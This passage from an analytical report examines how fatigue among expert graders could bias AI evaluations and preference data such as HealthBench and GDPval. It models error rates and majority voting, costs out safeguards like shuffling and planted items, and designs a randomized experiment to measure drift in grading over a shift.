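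Without measurements, researchers have had to assume how much fatigue affects annotators. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, simulated annotators whose performance fell by 2% or 4% when they were tired, and found that using a program to assign work based partly on mood and fatigue reduced errors. This shows what such a program could do if fatigue has roughly the assumed effect.

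HealthBench's records can't show whether a doctor would judge the same case differently on another day, because no doctor judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 15.8% of the variation in the judgements to the criterion and 2.4% to the doctor's general leniency. The other 81.8% includes both disagreement between doctors about particular cases and any day-to-day changes in a doctor's own judgement.

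To show how much the second kind could matter, Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline category, their second diagnosis matched their first only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency might make up 20% to 40% of the unexplained part, but they have no data to check this.

The small figure for leniency does not show whether fatigue affected the grading. If all 186 doctors became equally strict every afternoon, their averages would still be similar.

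### How tired grading would reach a model

Random mistakes do limited harm. Suppose that careful experts would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that a grader accidentally reverses the choice with probability e. The share of recorded choices for A is then

q = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

As long as e is below one half, mistakes pull q towards 50% but never make the worse answer look better on average, so a developer can make up for them by collecting more data. If e rises from 15% to 20%, the recorded preference shrinks from 70% to 60% of its true size. For two answers of similar quality, the developer would then need about (0.7/0.6)² = 1.36 times as many comparisons to measure the preference equally well.

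More data can't correct a shift that graders share. Suppose that tired graders check fewer facts and judge by length instead. Given two equally good answers, they choose the longer one half the time when fresh, but 60% of the time in the last quarter of the day. Over the whole day, they choose the longer answer in 52.5% of comparisons. A million more comparisons would only make that estimate more precise. The reward model would learn to score long answers slightly higher, and the AI would learn to write them. A late-day preference for confident answers would have a similar effect.

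It is unclear whether tired experts favour longer or more confident answers, and the direction of any bias may depend on the form of the task. Doctors judged that answers met the HealthBench criterion 77% of the time. A doctor who relied on expectation would therefore say "met" more often, but one who overlooked a good point would say "not met".

GDPval's graders compare pieces of work directly, so a grader who becomes stricter with all of them will still pick the same winner. In a yes-or-no test, growing stricter can put one model at a disadvantage if its answers are graded in the afternoon and another's in the morning. Neither method protects against graders increasingly favoring length or polish.

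Many projects have several experts grade each item and take the majority. If each of three graders is wrong with probability e, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³

The table below is illustrative and assumes that fresh graders are wrong 15% of the time and tired graders 20%. In the last column, all tired graders make their additional mistakes on the same items, such as those where a long, confident answer makes an error hard to spot.

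| Graders per item | Fresh | Tired, independent mistakes | Tired, additional mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 10.4% | 11.6% |
| 9 | 0.6% | 2.0% | 6.4% |

With three graders, the majority's error rate rises by about 70%, even though each grader's rises by only a third. Adding graders removes most independent mistakes, but in the last column every tired grader misgrades the same 6% or so of items, and adding more tired graders would not correct those errors.

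The starting figure of 15% is plausible. Two independent graders who are each wrong with probability e disagree 2e(1 − e) of the time. Doctors disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, which implies an error rate of about 13%, and GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, which implies roughly 18%. Both calculations assume that a right answer exists and that graders don't share mistakes. OpenAI also asked different experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost in GDPval, and they rated the model's version better about 23% of the time. The rise to 20% is invented, since nobody knows how much graders tire.

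HealthBench would benefit less from voting than the table suggests, because 94% of its cases had only two graders, who can't outvote each other.

Experts also write and check the criteria that automated graders apply. In *JHealthBench-L*, 18 main models each answered every conversation three times, and an AI system graded the answers. If a tired reviewer missed a faulty criterion, it could therefore distort 54 judgements of one conversation. Repeating the test wouldn't average out the error, because the fault would be the same each time.

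### Safeguards and their cost

If three experts each graded 1,000 items at 15 minutes an item, the project would take 750 expert hours. Patwardhan and colleagues value a 109-minute review at $86, based on median wages, which is about $47 an hour. The project would cost about $36,000 at that rate and $300,000 at the $400 an hour that PYMNTS reports for some lawyers. The table shows how much various safeguards would add to the cost.

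| Safeguard | Additional expert hours |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the items | 0 |
| Give each grader a different order | 0 |
| Pay for a 10-minute break after every 50 minutes of grading | 150 |
| Work three hours a day instead of six, with a 15-minute warm-up each day | 31 |
| Allow 18 minutes per item instead of 15 | 150 |
| Repeat 5% of the items, or plant as many with known answers | 38 |
| Use five graders per item instead of three | 500 |

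Shuffling is worthwhile even if fatigue has little effect, because a fixed order could put the same models at a disadvantage every time, as alphabetical grading did with students. But shuffling can also make more work for graders. GDPval tasks in the open set have up to 17 reference files, and a grader who returned to a task days later might have to reread them. For such tasks, it makes more sense to shuffle whole tasks and keep all the answers to each task together.

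Showing graders the items in different orders won't make their majority vote much more accurate. Suppose half of each grader's items come late and the error rate rises from 15% to 20% on those items, as before. If all three graders use the same order, the majority is wrong on 6.1% of early items and 10.4% of late ones, an average of 8.2%. With separate random orders, it is wrong on 8.1% of all items. The English mammogram trial also found no gain in cancer detection from reversing one reader's order. The main benefits of using different orders are fairness and a chance to measure any drift.

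The evidence for breaks is mixed. They slightly raised Danish pupils' test scores, but they had no clear effect on Swedish nurses' ratings, American judges' release decisions or English mammogram readers' sensitivity. On this evidence, breaks are easier to justify for the graders' comfort than as a way to improve accuracy. They may matter more for people who have been working since the previous evening, but none of these studies covers such people.

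Shorter sessions have better support from similar work, since the speaking-test raters did best in two-hour sessions. The schedule in the table goes further than that study's best schedule by also halving the working day, so it would require twice as many days or twice as many graders. If a company kept the same deadline and staff, each grader would have to work faster. Something similar happened to American trainee doctors, who had more patients when their shifts were shortened and made more serious errors.

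Evidence from courts and patent offices suggests that people choose the default more often when they have less time per item. More time would probably help graders with three-minute limits most, and do little for GDPval graders who already spend well over an hour on a comparison. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving some graders of AI output more time than others for the same items.

Repeated items can reveal drift, though not prevent it, if graders see some of them both early and late. Borgohain and Mariathas call such repeats the highest priority for future research. Graders may remember their first answer, so the second viewing should come days later. Items with known answers can also show which answer was right, which repeats alone can't.

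Two extra graders per item are the most expensive safeguard in the table. If tired graders make independent mistakes, the extra two would cut the majority's error rate from 10.4% to 5.8%, slightly below the rate for three fresh graders. If the mistakes added by fatigue are shared, the majority of five tired graders would still be wrong on 8.4% of items.

Some of those 500 hours might be better spent on making the items clearer. In HealthBench, doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% of cases in which the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Adding the missing facts could therefore reduce disagreement at any time of day, though these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed.

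Better grading software might also help. In Henley and Piorkowski's test, ten people reported less mental load with software that displayed the labelling rules beside each item than with a spreadsheet, and they took no longer. The researchers did not set out to measure accuracy.

It makes sense for a company to start with shuffling and planted items, which cost little and show whether accuracy falls. If it does, the company could then pay for breaks or longer time limits.

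### A test of grading by hour

A company could run the missing experiment inside an ordinary grading project. Graders would work six-hour shifts, with test items mixed among the real ones. A computer would randomly assign each test item to the first two hours or the last two, separately for each grader, so that easy and hard items were equally likely to come late.

The test items need known correct grades, which are hard to obtain when experts disagree so often. One method is to plant a definite fault in a sound answer, such as a wrong drug dose or an error in a spreadsheet formula. Half the test answers should contain a fault. The researchers could then calculate hits and false alarms to tell whether tired graders lose sensitivity or only change their decision threshold.

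A pilot should identify items that fresh graders get right about 85% of the time. Using only items on which a panel of experts agrees unanimously would be a mistake, because these tend to be easy and graders might get them right however tired they were.

The number of items needed in each slot is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is accuracy early in the shift and p₂ is accuracy late in it. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 85% to 80%, n is about 900 judgements per slot.

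That figure treats every judgement as independent, but the same graders would make many of them. Because each grader works in both slots, lasting differences in skill cancel out. Differences in how much people tire do not. A suitable model is

log-odds of a correct answer = aᵢ + bⱼ + (β + uᵢ) × late

where aᵢ is the skill of grader i, bⱼ is how easy item j is, and "late" is 1 in the last two hours and 0 in the first two. β is the average effect of working late in the shift, and uᵢ is how far grader i differs from that average.

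Suppose each grader does 30 test items per slot. If accuracy fell by the same amount for every grader, 30 graders would give about an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If the fall varied between graders with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, 30 graders would give only about a 70% chance of detecting the average fall. Getting back to 80% would take about 38 graders, or 1,140 judgements per slot.

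At 15 minutes each, the test items would take 570 expert hours, worth about $27,000 at GDPval's rate and $228,000 at $400 an hour. With two test items in each slot, every grader would need 15 shifts. The same number of GDPval-length comparisons would take more than 4,100 hours, so starting with shorter tasks would be better.

The researchers could test whether graders share a preference for longer answers by adding pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in length. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often graders choose the longer answer would take about 385 pairs per slot, or roughly 190 more hours, before allowing for repeated measurement. They could do the same with pairs of answers that differ only in how confident they sound.

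The time of day also has to vary independently of how long graders have been on shift. A computer could randomly assign each shift to start in the morning or early afternoon, so that shifts overlap as they did on the Swedish nurse line. Graders should also record when they woke up and whether they had already worked elsewhere that day. They should get the same time per item in both slots, so that a late rush to meet a quota isn't mistaken for fatigue.

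Selective dropout could hide a real effect. If graders may stop whenever they like, the most tired will leave early, and the late slot will contain mostly those who still feel alert. Paying for the full shift would keep more graders at work. The researchers should also report how many late items went ungraded. They should publish the analysis plan before collecting data, ideally as a registered report.

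Even a well-run test of this size would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, so finding no change would not rule out a fall of two or three points. Detecting a fall from 85% to 83% would require about 5,300 judgements per slot, before allowing for repeated measurement.
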